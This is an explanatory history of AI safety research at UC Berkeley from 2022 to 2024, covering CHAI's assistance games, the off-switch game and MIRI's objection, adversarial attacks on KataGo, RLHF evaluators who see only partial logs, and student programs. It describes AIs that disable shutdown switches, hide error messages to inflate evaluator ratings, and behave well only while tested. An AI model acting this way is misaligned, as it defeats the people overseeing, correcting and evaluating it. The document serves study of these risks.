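# AI safety at UC Berkeley, 2022 to 2024: the Center for Human-Compatible AI and the student groups

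## CHAI before the boom, 2016 to spring 2022

AI safety research tries to keep artificial intelligence systems from doing serious harm, including the harm that could follow if people lost control of systems more capable than themselves. The main academic group doing this research at the University of California, Berkeley, is the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), which the computer scientist Stuart Russell founded in 2016 and directs. From autumn 2022, undergraduates built a second group, the Berkeley AI Safety Initiative for Students (BASIS). By then Russell had spent six years at CHAI arguing that AI research rested on a mistaken definition of its goal.

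### Founding and money

Russell co-wrote *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, one of the field's most widely used textbooks, so the criticism came from well inside the profession. His standing mattered to Open Philanthropy, the foundation (since renamed Coefficient Giving) that paid for the launch. Its *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible AI (2016)* says that the foundation knew of no comparably senior mainstream academic who was more focused on the risks of advanced AI. It also says that an academic center would make it easier for researchers to learn about AI safety and perhaps move into it, and would help establish the subject within mainstream machine learning. Russell told Conn (2016), in *New Center for Human-Compatible AI*, that he hoped to find PhD students and postdocs and start training them to carry on the work.

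He already had roughly $340,000 from the Future of Life Institute, $280,000 from the Pentagon's research agency DARPA and $1.5 million over ten years from the Leverhulme Trust, but most of it had a planned use. He estimated that a fully funded center could spend $1.5 million to $2 million in its first year and later about $7 million a year. Open Philanthropy gave $5,555,550 over five years, or about $1.1 million a year. It also forecast a 50% chance that within two years the center would be spending at least $2 million a year and would have a reasonably good reputation with at least one of the foundation's technical advisers.

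Two more direct grants followed. Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible AI (2019)* lists $200,000 over two years, from November 2019, for research by graduate students and postdocs. In January 2021, Open Philanthropy renewed its support with a five-year grant to expand research and student training, which totaled $11,955,246 as of an April 2024 update. The three grants now add up to about $17.7 million. A tally on the EA Forum's *Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence* page put all of Open Philanthropy's support at just over $17.1 million in June 2022, which suggests that the renewal was then about $600,000 smaller. The same tally lists the next largest donor, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, at just under $780,000. CHAI therefore depended heavily on Open Philanthropy, and even the renewal, at about $2.4 million a year, was only about a third of what Russell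 had said a full-sized center could use.

### A center inside a university

CHAI cannot admit students because it is a research center, not a department. According to its *Work With Us* page, would-be PhD students must apply to the ordinary Berkeley graduate programs, and CHAI can neither review their applications nor comment on them. CHAI's people will discuss supervision only after a program has admitted the student. The center hires postdocs itself, for two years with a possible third, on the university's salary scales. The faculty investigators are professors with departments and students of their own. Affiliates have a looser tie, and many work elsewhere. Eight who joined between mid-2020 and the end of 2021 included computer scientists at Oxford, the Sorbonne and Brussels, the chair of Berkeley's philosophy department, and the author Brian Christian. CHAI sits within the Berkeley AI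 Research Lab and has branches at Cornell and Michigan. It relies mainly on gifts, with some help from outside charities such as the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI).

*CHAI Progress Report* (Russell, 2022) lists 9 faculty investigators, 18 affiliate faculty, around 30 graduate and postdoctoral researchers (roughly 25 of them PhD students) and 5 staff at the center in April 2022, besides undergraduates and interns. These numbers are probably a little out of date. CHAI (2020) gave the same figures for the first three groups in September 2020, yet the 2022 report also counts eight new affiliates and eight new graduate students since the middle of that year. Departures could have exactly balanced the arrivals, but more likely somebody reused the old paragraph, since it still refers to the center's "first four years".

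In the eighteen months to the end of 2021, CHAI's researchers published 54 papers, most of them aimed at the big general conferences on machine learning and robotics. This was policy, because Russell wanted the mainstream to take up his ideas and thought that solutions were irrelevant if people ignored them. The papers also ranged well beyond those ideas, to subjects such as image classifiers that fail on unusual photographs and robots that learn by imitation. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, also among the 54, introduced an exam for language models that AI companies went on to use for years. CHAI's PhD students did not have to work on Russell's program, and many worked on other topics.

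### The standard model and the assistance game

The research program starts from how people usually build AI. In reinforcement learning, an AI system tries actions, receives a numerical reward for the results, and adjusts its behavior to collect more reward over time. Somebody has to write the rule that turns results into numbers. This is easy for the board game Go, where the rule can simply reward winning, but nobody knows how to write one for "be a good assistant." Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) avoids this problem by training an AI system to produce behavior that human evaluators rate highly, so their ratings replace a hand-written rule.

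Russell calls the usual arrangement the "standard model". People fix an objective, the machine optimizes it, and everyone assumes that the objective is complete and correct. In *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) pointed out that control theorists, economists and statisticians also work this way. He thought it was a mistake for machines in the real world, because people are very unlikely to manage to write down everything they care about. A more capable machine makes the problem worse, because it pursues the faulty objective more effectively and takes steps to stop anyone from interfering. His everyday example was social media, where software that maximizes "engagement" chooses what billions of people read.

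CHAI's alternative rests on three principles, which Russell had also set out for general readers in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*:

1. The machine's only objective is to help people realize the future they prefer.
2. The machine is explicitly uncertain about what those preferences are.
3. Human behavior provides the evidence about them.

"Behavior" here includes choices, commands, requests, permissions and even inaction. The standard model is the extreme case in which uncertainty is zero. RLHF also uses evidence from humans, but it meets the second principle only in part, if at all, because people supply their ratings during training and the method doesn't require the finished system to stay unsure of what they want or to keep asking.

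An assistance game expresses the principles mathematically. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gave the first formal definition, using its title as the game's name. The two players, a human and a robot, receive the same reward, which the human's preferences determine. Only the human knows the reward function. The robot begins with a prior, a probability for each reward function the human might have, and revises those probabilities as it watches the human act.

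Inverse reinforcement learning, an older technique that Russell had helped to develop, also infers goals from behavior, but it treats the person as acting alone. In an assistance game, the human knows that the robot is watching and so has a reason to teach it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that a person who acts as they would alone can leave both players worse off than one who takes the robot's learning into account. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) illustrates a limit of treating the person as acting alone. In its example, a person who wants tea will boil the kettle, while a person who wants any hot drink may either boil the kettle or start the coffee machine. A robot that sees the person boil the kettle can consider tea more likely, but it can never become sure, however rational the person is, because everything a tea drinker would do also suits someone who wants any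 hot drink.

These games are hard to solve. The 2016 paper reduced the problem to planning with hidden information, a type of problem that quickly becomes too large to solve exactly, and offered an approximate method. Ten years later, researchers were still looking for special cases in which an efficient calculation gives the best answer.

### Why a machine might accept the off switch

The best-known result about assistance games concerns shutdown. A machine with a fixed goal has a reason to protect itself even if nobody gave it a survival instinct, since, as Russell likes to put it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) asked what would change that. Their robot can carry out its plan immediately without consulting the human, switch itself off for a payoff of 0, or announce the plan and wait for the human to either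 allow it or press the off switch.

If the plan is worth +4 to the human with probability 0.6 and −5 with probability 0.4, acting at once is worth 0.6 × 4 − 0.4 × 5 = 0.4 on average. If the human knows which kind of plan it is, she lets the good one go ahead and stops the bad one, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 0 = 2.4. The robot gains 2.0 by leaving the switch alone, which is the expected loss that her veto prevents.

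In general, write *U* for the value of the plan to the human and π(*U*) for the probability that she lets it go ahead. The incentive to wait is then

Δ = E[π(*U*) *U*] − max{E[*U*], 0},

where E means the average over the robot's beliefs. If the human always chooses correctly, Δ is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks that the plan might be good and might be bad. Her decision works like a free piece of information.

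The gain from waiting disappears if the robot is certain. A robot certain that the plan is worth +4 gets 4 whether it acts or waits, so any chance of a mistaken veto makes acting the better choice. Human error can also remove the gain when the robot is uncertain. If the human decides by tossing a coin, waiting is worth 0.2 and acting is worth 0.4, so the robot does better to disable the switch. The table keeps the payoffs at +4 and −5 and varies only the robot's confidence. Its last column gives the error rate at which waiting stops being better than acting, assuming the human errs equally often on good and bad plans.

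| Probability that the plan is good | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting, if the human never errs | Error rate at which waiting stops paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.40 | 2.40 | 45% |
| 0.80 | 2.20 | 3.20 | 24% |
| 0.95 | 3.55 | 3.80 | 6% |
| 0.99 | 3.91 | 3.96 | 1% |
| 1.00 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 0% |

A robot should defer to even a very poor supervisor when it is 60% confident, but only to a nearly perfect one when it is 99% confident.

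Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used a kinder model of error, in which people go wrong mostly when little is at stake, and found the same trade-off. When the robot's beliefs about *U* follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², they showed that

Δ = σ² E[π′(*U*)] − |μ| Pr(*C*).

Here π′ measures how sharply the human's willingness to allow a plan rises with the plan's value, and *C* is the event that she overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is what the robot gains from a human who responds to the facts. The second is what it would lose if a random event, such as a lightning strike, triggered the off switch. The second term should sometimes outweigh the first. The paper's example is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, which should not give the child an off switch.

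Designers also cannot simply make the robot more uncertain. A robot that is less sure than its evidence warrants is easy to stop but not very useful, and it loses more of its usefulness as the number of actions it has to choose among grows. The safety of the arrangement therefore depends on the robot being uncertain by the right amount and about the right things.

### The objection from fully updated deference

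In the off-switch game, the human's decision is the robot's only source of new information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues admitted that this was an important limitation, because a robot with another source might disable the switch, learn what it needs, and then decide. In the example above, a robot that could find out for itself whether the plan is worth +4 or −5 would also earn 2.4. If the human errs even 5% of the time, waiting for her earns the robot only 2.18, so it does better by finding out for itself.

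That would be harmless if the robot always learned the truth. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Eliezer Yudkowsky's research group, based its main criticism of CHAI on the case where it doesn't, and called the problem "fully updated deference". Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) explains it with a machine whose prior is badly wrong. The machine assumes that people want the universe full of paperclips and is unsure only about the color. When people rush to switch it off, it can resist, learn their favorite color, and then make paperclips in that color, an option the simple game leaves out. It rates this above shutdown because people left to themselves would not make the paperclips at all. If it can foresee that it will one day have all the evidence worth collecting, it has a reason to resist now, before it has finished learning.

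Carey (2017) reached a similar conclusion in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, a paper that MIRI supported, by assuming only a bug. In his game a risky action is worth 2 − 52θ to the human, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so she gains 2 or loses 50. A safe action is always worth 1. One robot in ten has a sign error and computes 2 + 52θ, a gain of 2 or 54, so it takes the risky action whatever she recommends. In one game out of twenty the error coincides with θ = 1 and she loses 50, which averages to a loss of 2.5 per game. Since she can never win more than 2, no strategy of hers makes the game worth playing. Adding an off switch does not help, because the faulty robot calculates a gain of 54 and ignores the command.

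A switch that works whether or not the robot agrees does help. The human then recommends the safe action, the sound robots take it, she shuts the faulty ones down, and the average is 0.9. But a faulty robot will get around the switch if it can. Carey tried rewarding the robot for shutting down. A large reward made the sound robots shut down as well, while a reward that only made up for the lost opportunity failed if the robot gained even a trivial benefit from avoiding the switch. He concluded that designers should aim for a small shutdown module that they could verify separately and that would work even if much of the rest of the system was wrong. In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), Critch, a research scientist at CHAI, and Krueger cite Carey for the warning that a machine may still resist correction if its designers specify its uncertainty badly.

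Russell replied to MIRI in an exchange that Astral Codex Ten published in October 2022. He said the paperclip machine could exist only if its designers had assigned zero probability to everything that people actually want. A machine with a broad, weak prior would narrow it gradually while acting cautiously, asking permission and continuing to observe. He also fitted the resisting machine into the original game by treating its plan as "do nothing and keep watching". If that plan is guaranteed to be harmless, there is no problem to solve. Otherwise, the machine has the usual reason to let people decide. He added that a near miss would still be a good outcome, since a machine that secured 99.9% of the value people could possibly get would probably do far better for them than they could do unaided.

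Yudkowsky answered that a machine stops learning when more evidence is no longer worth gathering, which can happen well short of certainty. He expected that any learning rule people knew how to write would leave the machine with values far from human ones at that point.

Neither man disputes the theorem, but they disagree about whether anyone can write a prior, and a rule for interpreting human behavior, that would let the machine reach the truth. Carey's case looks like the harder one for CHAI, because an off switch is meant for times when something in the program is wrong, and in his example a single wrong character turns a loss of 50 into an apparent gain of 54. The objection is strongest, though, for a machine that has little left to learn from people. A machine with a sound prior does have an incentive to defer to people while they remain its best source of evidence.

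Russell expected the learning rule to be hard to find. A machine that assumes people act rationally and watches someone lose at chess will conclude that the loser wanted to lose. Preferences also change over time, and a machine might learn to nudge them toward whatever is easiest to satisfy.

### Spring 2022

MIRI also had the more practical complaint that nobody knew where to put a prior over human preferences when training a modern neural network. Developers train these networks by adjusting millions or billions of numbers until the output scores well. Russell replied that this was true only of systems built on large neural networks, known as deep learning, and that future AI might combine deep learning with parts that people could program directly.

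That spring, in *If We Succeed*, he had predicted that over the coming decade the field would probably move away from end-to-end deep learning and back toward modular systems built on logic and probability, with neural networks processing raw images and sound. He acknowledged that many of his colleagues disagreed. He found language models such as OpenAI's GPT-3 intriguing, but considered their grasp of language brittle and "often parrot-like", and he thought it too optimistic to expect that more data and computing power would be enough to reach general-purpose AI. In November 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, a large neural network that it had trained with RLHF.

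## CHAI's research and public role, 2022 to 2024

Between May 2022 and April 2023, the period in which ChatGPT appeared, CHAI's student researchers published 32 papers, according to Russell's *Progress Report* (2023). Four students finished their PhDs, and CHAI added three postdocs, two graduate students and four affiliate faculty. The year's work covered assistance games, recommender systems (the software that picks what people see on social media), attacks on deep learning systems, cooperation between agents, and the social effects of AI.

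### What "provably" was meant to promise

CHAI held its first government-funded workshop on October 7–9, 2022, a few weeks before ChatGPT's release. The 51 attendees met in Berkeley to plan research on "provably safe and beneficial" AI. They included AI researchers, control theorists, specialists in proving software correct, philosophers, lawyers and officials. The US National Science Foundation paid for the workshop, and its records list a grant of $93,856. According to CHAI's *NSF Convergence Accelerator Workshop* page, the agency would use the workshop's report, and one from a sister workshop on ethical design, to decide whether to fund a program of up to $40 million over three years.

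"Provably" was a promise about both the machine's goal and its software. In his *Safe AI* slides, Russell (2023) described a provably beneficial machine as one that solves an assistance game, so that a more capable machine produces better outcomes. That is a theorem about an ideal player, and CHAI had earlier qualified the claim with "under some conditions".

Russell used the name "well-founded AI" for a method that was meant to let engineers prove a system would work in unexpected situations as well as expected ones. They would build the system from parts with exact meanings, prove properties of those parts, and derive the behavior of the whole. His main candidate for the parts was probabilistic programming, in which a programmer states what is uncertain and how evidence bears on it. He also wanted software to carry a proof of safety, and hardware that would not run any program without one.

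Large language models made this harder to deliver. Nobody designs their components, so none has a stated meaning that a proof could start from. In his slides, Russell asks whether these models form internal goals to imitate people better, and gives Microsoft's answer as "We have no idea".

A proof also needs a precise statement to prove. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), which includes Russell's work among its main examples, proposes a formal safety specification, a model of the world, and a verifier that checks the system against both. For a robot arm, the specification might be that it never touches a person, and much of the world model would come from physics. For a chatbot that will discuss anything, someone would have to define harm formally and model the people who read the answers. Researchers still pursued the approach despite these difficulties. *Guaranteed Safe AI Workshop* describes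 an April 2024 meeting in Berkeley of scientists who had arrived at it independently.

### Beating a superhuman Go program

CHAI's most widely noticed result of the period concerned KataGo, the strongest publicly available program for the board game Go. In Go, two players take turns placing stones, and a player captures enemy stones by surrounding them. KataGo plays far better than any human. It uses a neural network to suggest moves and estimate who is winning, and then searches ahead through possible continuations. Researchers measure the search in "visits", roughly the number of positions the program examines before each move.

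Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a program to beat the Go program KataGo in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022). The team came from MIT, Berkeley and the nonprofit FAR AI, and included Russell. KataGo had learned by playing against itself. The attacker played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own side of each game, so that it would exploit KataGo rather than imitate it. When it looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It could run that network on any position but had no access to the numbers inside it. The attacker began by playing at random, so the researchers first matched it against early, weak versions of KataGo. They moved it to stronger versions whenever it won often enough, and finally gave the strongest version more and more search.

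The first attacker was trained with 0.13% as much computing power as KataGo and won 99.9% of its games when KataGo played without search. It won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the computer scoring rules. This was close to a technicality, and the researchers blocked it by forbidding KataGo to pass while passing could still affect the result. They then trained a new attacker against the patched program, using about 14% as much computing power as KataGo's training.

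The new attacker found a real weakness. It gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captures the ring. KataGo usually rates its chance of winning above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. More search makes KataGo harder to beat but doesn't remove the weakness. At 10 million visits, which can take over an hour per move on a good home computer, KataGo still lost 36 games out of 50. The attacker itself plays Go badly and loses to human amateurs.

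People could also use the attacker's strategy. Kellin Pelrine, a co-author and strong amateur, studied the attacker's games and then won more than 90% of his own against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, without a computer's help. Russell put Pelrine's rating at about 2300, the bot's at about 5200 and the human champion's at about 3800. Pelrine won even after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, an advantage that would make a human professional practically certain to beat anyone.

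KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of its training games from ring positions. The old attacker soon stopped winning, but it began winning again after further training. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) then tested this defense after much more training, along with two others. One was a nine-round contest in which attacker and defender took turns training to beat each other. The other was a new Go program built on a vision transformer, a different type of neural network from KataGo's, to check whether KataGo's type caused the weakness. The table gives the win rates of attackers that the researchers trained against each target.

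| Target | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, no defense | no search | 100% |
| KataGo, 2022, no defense | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, 2022, no defense | 10 million | 72% |
| KataGo trained on ring positions, May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo trained on ring positions, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after the nine-round contest | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer program | 65,536 | 78% |

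All the attackers in the table won with some form of the ring trick. The defenses made attacks harder to carry out, and each worked well against attacks the program had already played against. After the nine-round contest, one new attacker won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. The programs never learned the general lesson about rings, which a human can teach a beginner. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause, because a program that plays only itself may never explore such positions.

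Russell concluded that these programs do not really "understand" Go, and that every kind of deep learning system has severe and unpredictable weaknesses. The experiments are good evidence of such weaknesses in Go, where conditions favored the defender because the rules are fixed, the possible moves are few, and the program was already superhuman. But they don't show that a well-founded program could play equally well, and the October workshop had left open how much such methods could achieve.

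### When evaluators see only part of the work

RLHF trains an AI assistant on the judgments of people who may see only part of what it did. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) works out the consequences. In its main example, an assistant has installed a graphics driver and must decide what to do about CUDA, a package that lets programs use the graphics chip for general computing. The assistant can skip CUDA, install it normally, or install it with a command that discards error messages. The evaluator reads only a log, which is blank both when the assistant skips CUDA and when an installation with discarded error messages fails.

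Suppose, for illustration, that a working installation is worth 6, a failure with an error message −4, a hidden failure −5 and no attempt 0, and that installation works half the time. Installing normally is worth 0.5 × 6 − 0.5 × 4 = 1 on average, while hiding errors is worth 0.5 × 6 − 0.5 × 5 = 0.5. Now suppose the evaluator thinks a blank log has only a 10% chance of meaning a hidden failure rather than no attempt. The evaluator then values a blank log at −0.5 and hiding errors at 0.5 × 6 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 2.75. Training rewards are based on what the evaluator believes, so the assistant learns to hide errors. Normal installation would score higher only if the evaluator were more than 80% sure that a blank log meant a hidden failure.

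An evaluator who is too suspicious also causes problems. In a related example, the log shows nothing when an installation succeeds, so a distrustful evaluator assumes the assistant did nothing. The assistant learns to print a long, detailed log that the evaluator would rather not read.

The general result uses two quantities. Let *G* be the true value of what the assistant did, and *G*obs the value that the evaluator expects after seeing the evidence. The overestimation error is the amount by which *G*obs exceeds *G*, or zero if it doesn't, and the underestimation error is the reverse. Compared with some reference behavior, an assistant shows

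- **deceptive inflation** if its average overestimation error and its average *G*obs are both higher;
- **overjustification** if its average underestimation error and its average *G* are both lower.

With unlimited comparisons, RLHF selects the behavior with the highest average *G*obs. Suppose this behavior is not truly the best, and the truly best behavior has a lower average *G*obs. Lang and colleagues proved that the learned behavior must then show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, provided that the same events always produce the same evidence. The learned behavior has a higher *G*obs and a lower *G* than the best one, so its *G*obs minus *G* is larger. That difference equals overestimation minus underestimation, so the learned behavior must have more overestimation or less underestimation than the best one.

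The theorem describes what form RLHF's failure takes, but not how often it occurs. It also assumes that evaluators do not know the assistant's strategy. If they knew it exactly and reasoned perfectly, the problem would disappear.

One remedy is to model what the evaluator believes and correct for it. In four small tests with a simulated evaluator, ordinary RLHF never produced the best behavior, while the corrected version did in three. But correction can't recover information missing from the feedback. For example, a successful CUDA installation looks the same to the evaluator whether or not the assistant suppressed errors, so her choices can't reveal how she values each case.

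### When the system can change what people want

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) drops Lang and colleagues' assumption that the evaluator's preferences stay fixed. In its model, a person has a changing mental state that includes preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each state has its own reward function, and the machine's actions can move the person between states. A situation is "normatively ambiguous" if no single course of action is best under the reward function of every state the person could reach.

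Carroll and colleagues give the example of Bob, whose recommender system can show him conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Bob initially rates seeing a conspiracy theory at −100, but exposure turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who rates it at +100. If leaving him alone counts as 0 and the system scores each step by his preferences at that step, showing him conspiracy theories for three steps scores −100 + 100 + 100 = 100. The system therefore converts him, and he ends up satisfied. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained to collect clicks over time follow roughly this rule.

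Scoring everything by Bob's original preferences would protect him only if he starts out skeptical. If he is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns his preferences, it will keep him that way. If he drifts back to his old views on his own, it will try to make him a conspiracy theorist again. The paper compares eight possible rules.

| Whose preferences count | Main weakness |
|---|---|
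| The person's at each moment | Rewards turning people into someone easier to please |
| The person's at the end | Ignores everything the person objected to along the way |
| The person's at the start | Locks in early views, and can still make the later person miserable |
| Those the person would have had without the system | Gives up on helping people improve on that path, and can still allow harmful influence |
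| The person's at each moment, with all influence forbidden | Often leaves the system nothing to do |
| The person's right now, looking one step ahead | Makes the system less capable, and still permits clickbait |
| One set that somebody declares correct | Somebody has to choose it |
| All the person's possible selves, none of whom may end up worse off than if the system did nothing | Often leaves the system nothing to do |

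RLHF, as companies apply it to chatbots, resembles the second rule because people judge an answer after reading it. An answer that flatters or persuades the reader can therefore score well.

The examples are tiny and the numbers invented, so they can't show how large the effect is in real products, but they do show that each rule fails in at least one case. Better data would not settle the matter, because the system in the example already knows everything about Bob's preferences and how they change. The mathematics can't settle it either, because the same numbers with a different story can make the influence look like good teaching.

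### Assistance games at scale

Bob is also a difficult case for assistance games, in which the machine has one fixed set of preferences to learn. Bob has two, and learning both doesn't determine which one the machine should serve.

None of the three studies used an assistance game to build anything. The Go attack used ordinary reinforcement learning. Lang and colleagues did treat RLHF as a special case of an assistance problem, and their remedy of modeling the evaluator's beliefs belongs to the same tradition. But in these studies, Russell's framework mainly provided reasons to distrust systems that other people had built. One practical obstacle to building with assistance games was that experiments with them had generally involved about ten possible goals or fewer.

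Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) studied a much larger game in *AssistanceZero*. A person and an AI assistant build a house together in a version of the video game Minecraft, on a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 blocks. Only the person can see the plan, and there are more than 10^400 possible plans. Both players gain a point for each correct change and lose one for each mistake, whoever makes it. The team included Russell, and an Open Philanthropy grant to CHAI helped pay for the work.

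A standard reinforcement learning method failed because most of the assistant's guesses early in training were wrong and lost points, so it learned to build almost nothing. AssistanceZero separates predicting from acting. One part of its neural network estimates the probability of each type of block at each position in the finished house, and another predicts the person's next move. AssistanceZero then uses those predictions to plan, with a search like the one in Go programs. Working with a simulated person, it built 27% of the house and cut the person's building actions from 200 to 158. The best version of the standard method built 7% and cut the person's actions to 191.

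The researchers then built a more realistic simulated person from recordings of five people playing, and trained assistants in three ways. The first two imitate the training of commercial coding assistants and the early stage of chatbot training.

| Assistant | Person's building actions | Share of the house built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| None | 245 | n/a |
| Trained to predict the person's moves | 240 | 2% |
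| The same, then trained to copy an expert helper | 241 | 3% |
| AssistanceZero | 179 | 26% |

After a practice round, sixteen real people also built a house alone and with three different helpers, in varying order. On a five-point scale of helpfulness, they rated the expert human 4.0, AssistanceZero 3.1, and the assistant that copied an expert 1.7. They needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Several were impressed that after they removed one misplaced block, AssistanceZero often removed the others like it.

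This is good evidence that size alone does not make assistance games intractable. It also partly answers MIRI's complaint that nobody knew where to put a prior over preferences in a neural network, because AssistanceZero's network outputs explicit predictions about the goal. But the prior was easy to provide in this task because the assistant trained on a collection of houses, its goal was always another house, and the scoring rule was exact. There is no such collection for everything that people care about.

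The comparison with current methods is weaker than it looks. Laidlaw and colleagues did not test full RLHF, which they considered hard to apply to a shared building task, and the assistant that copied an expert learned from only about nine recorded games of expert help. They left language models to future work, proposing that one model simulate a user with a hidden task while another judges whether the assistant completed it.

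### Russell in public

Russell's public work grew much faster than his framework's applications. His own selection of his media appearances and articles for the year includes more than thirty from after ChatGPT's release. In March 2023 he signed an open letter that asked AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months, but the companies did not pause. CNN, India's *Business Today* and *Beijing News* interviewed him about the letter.

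He also met many officials. For the first half of 2023, CHAI's own report lists meetings with 10 Downing Street, the US State Department, Representative Bill Foster, and a Singaporean minister, as well as several calls about the EU's AI Act with members of the European Parliament and European Commission negotiators. The report's introduction names Senate majority leader Charles Schumer among the members of Congress Russell engaged with, but its dated list includes only a meeting with Schumer's staff.

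CHAI's claims about its influence warrant more caution than its record of events. Russell's report describes his involvement as "instrumental" in getting recommender systems classed as high-risk in the AI Act. The European Parliament backed that change in mid-2023, but the law passed in 2024 does not list recommender systems among its high-risk uses. CHAI itself is the source for the extent of Russell's influence on Parliament's position.

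The report also describes a Supreme Court brief on social media algorithms that CHAI scientist Jonathan Stray co-wrote. The brief argued that a platform's liability should depend on whether it contributed to harm, regardless of the type of algorithm it used. According to the report, the brief came up in oral argument in the case, *Gonzalez v. Google*. In May 2023 the Court sent the case back to a lower court without deciding how the liability law applied to recommendations, although the report says the Court "ultimately agreed" that making platforms liable for users' speech was the wrong approach.

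In October 2023, CHAI publicized a consensus paper on the risks of advanced AI, including an irreversible loss of human control. It also publicized a joint call by Chinese and Western scientists for global cooperation. Russell's most specific proposal came in *Regulating Advanced Artificial Agents*, an article that he and four co-authors published in *Science* in April 2024. In announcing it, CHAI urged governments to prepare for AI systems that "cannot be safely tested". The article was about agents that plan far ahead. A sufficiently capable one may recognize a test and behave well until the test is over, so passing is weak evidence that it is safe. Russell and his co-authors therefore proposed that governments ban the development of sufficiently capable agents of this kind and control the resources needed to make them.

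## Undergraduate organizing: BASIS and its research program, from autumn 2022

Most of CHAI's researchers were PhD students or postdocs. In autumn 2022, the undergraduates in BASIS started a reading group for people at an earlier stage. By the following spring, BASIS also had a DeCal (a student-taught Berkeley course for credit) on AI safety. The group, listed on the EA Forum as the Berkeley AI Safety Student Initiative, describes its interest there as "robust, interpretable, and safe machine learning systems". That wording is closer to mainstream machine learning than to assistance games, although Russell was the group's faculty adviser.

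BASIS had its widest influence through the Supervised Program for Alignment Research (SPAR), which it launched in spring 2023. Alignment means getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend.

### Why the students wanted a research program

BASIS (2023) explained its reasoning in an account of SPAR's first round. The organizers thought that a student group's main job was to produce alignment researchers who would otherwise have done something else. Many university groups already taught introductory courses modeled on the AI Safety Fundamentals curriculum, but there was no equally common next step for capable students who finished one and wanted to go further. The organizers had also noticed that many of the strongest students cared more about research than about other programs. Research projects would also help the organizers identify promising students, and might produce useful results.

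Several university groups had already tried small research programs, but had generally run short of organizers' time and of researchers willing to supervise. BASIS thought one central administration could serve students at many universities. MATS, a training program for new alignment researchers, relied mostly on well-established mentors, but BASIS expected that a graduate student, or someone still training at MATS, could direct a few undergraduates. It believed that many such people had projects ready to start and would welcome a team.

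A commenter on the SPAR (2023) post on the forum LessWrong objected to the claim about spotting promise, quoting the phrase "a very strong signal" and warning that such judgments are noisy. The commenter argued that a good result can come from luck or able collaborators, and that a bad one is poor evidence that a newcomer lacks potential. The organizers' text now has "signal" in place of the quoted phrase.

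It is also unclear how many new researchers a program like this creates. In a discussion of its *Lessons from a year of university AI safety field building*, Georgia Tech's AI Safety Initiative estimated that fewer than 5% of the new undergraduates who sought out its research projects had no earlier exposure to technical research. The group saw more value in helping students produce their first AI safety publication. If Berkeley's students were similar, SPAR would mainly have drawn existing researchers into AI safety.

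### The first round, spring 2023

BASIS took SPAR's name and much of its material from Stanford AI Alignment, a student group that already ran a Supervised Program in Alignment Research. The Berkeley organizers thanked Gabe Mukobi and Aaron Scher for sharing the material. Mukobi, who founded the Stanford group, was later admitted to Berkeley's computer science PhD program. BASIS also drew on a program at Oxford.

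A few weeks before the semester, the organizers wrote to AI safety researchers around Berkeley and San Francisco, asking for project proposals and the qualifications needed for each. Twelve researchers responded, though one organizer had expected only three to five projects. Most of the proposals required strong experience in deep learning or reinforcement learning.

BASIS advertised the program in the first week of classes and gave students about a week to apply, until January 25, a schedule typical of technology clubs at Berkeley. People elsewhere could apply through a separate form with the same deadline, but mentors saw the Berkeley applications first. Mentors chose their own teams, deciding how many people to take and how selective to be, and many held interviews.

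They accepted 17 of 34 Berkeley applicants and 21 of 62 applicants from elsewhere. Although Berkeley students had an advantage, students from elsewhere filled more than half of the 38 places. Successful applicants tended to have good machine learning research experience already, which is broadly consistent with Georgia Tech's estimate.

The reading group was only one semester old, and the organizers did not want to restrict SPAR to people who had already studied AI safety, so they required participants without the equivalent of AI Safety Fundamentals to take the DeCal. BASIS believed that combining the course with a project made its members much stronger technically, though it offered no measurements. Berkeley participants could earn research credit for their projects through Russell.

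BASIS mostly left the projects to their mentors during the semester. It held a weekend retreat with Stanford AI Alignment, where researchers gave talks and answered students' questions. The round ended with project presentations.

Only three of the twelve supervisors came from CHAI. Three worked at FAR AI, four were at MATS, and the other two came from Redwood Research, a nonprofit lab in Berkeley, and the AI company Anthropic. Kellin Pelrine, the amateur who had beaten a superhuman Go program by hand, supervised a project on misinformation. Leon Lang, who was later lead author on the CHAI study of evaluators who see only part of an assistant's work, proposed a project on AI agents that evade shutdown. Erik Jenner of CHAI led a review of ways to describe a computation more simply. Anthropic's Zac Hatfield-Dodds offered work on open-source software instead of a research question, so that students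 could build research engineering skills.

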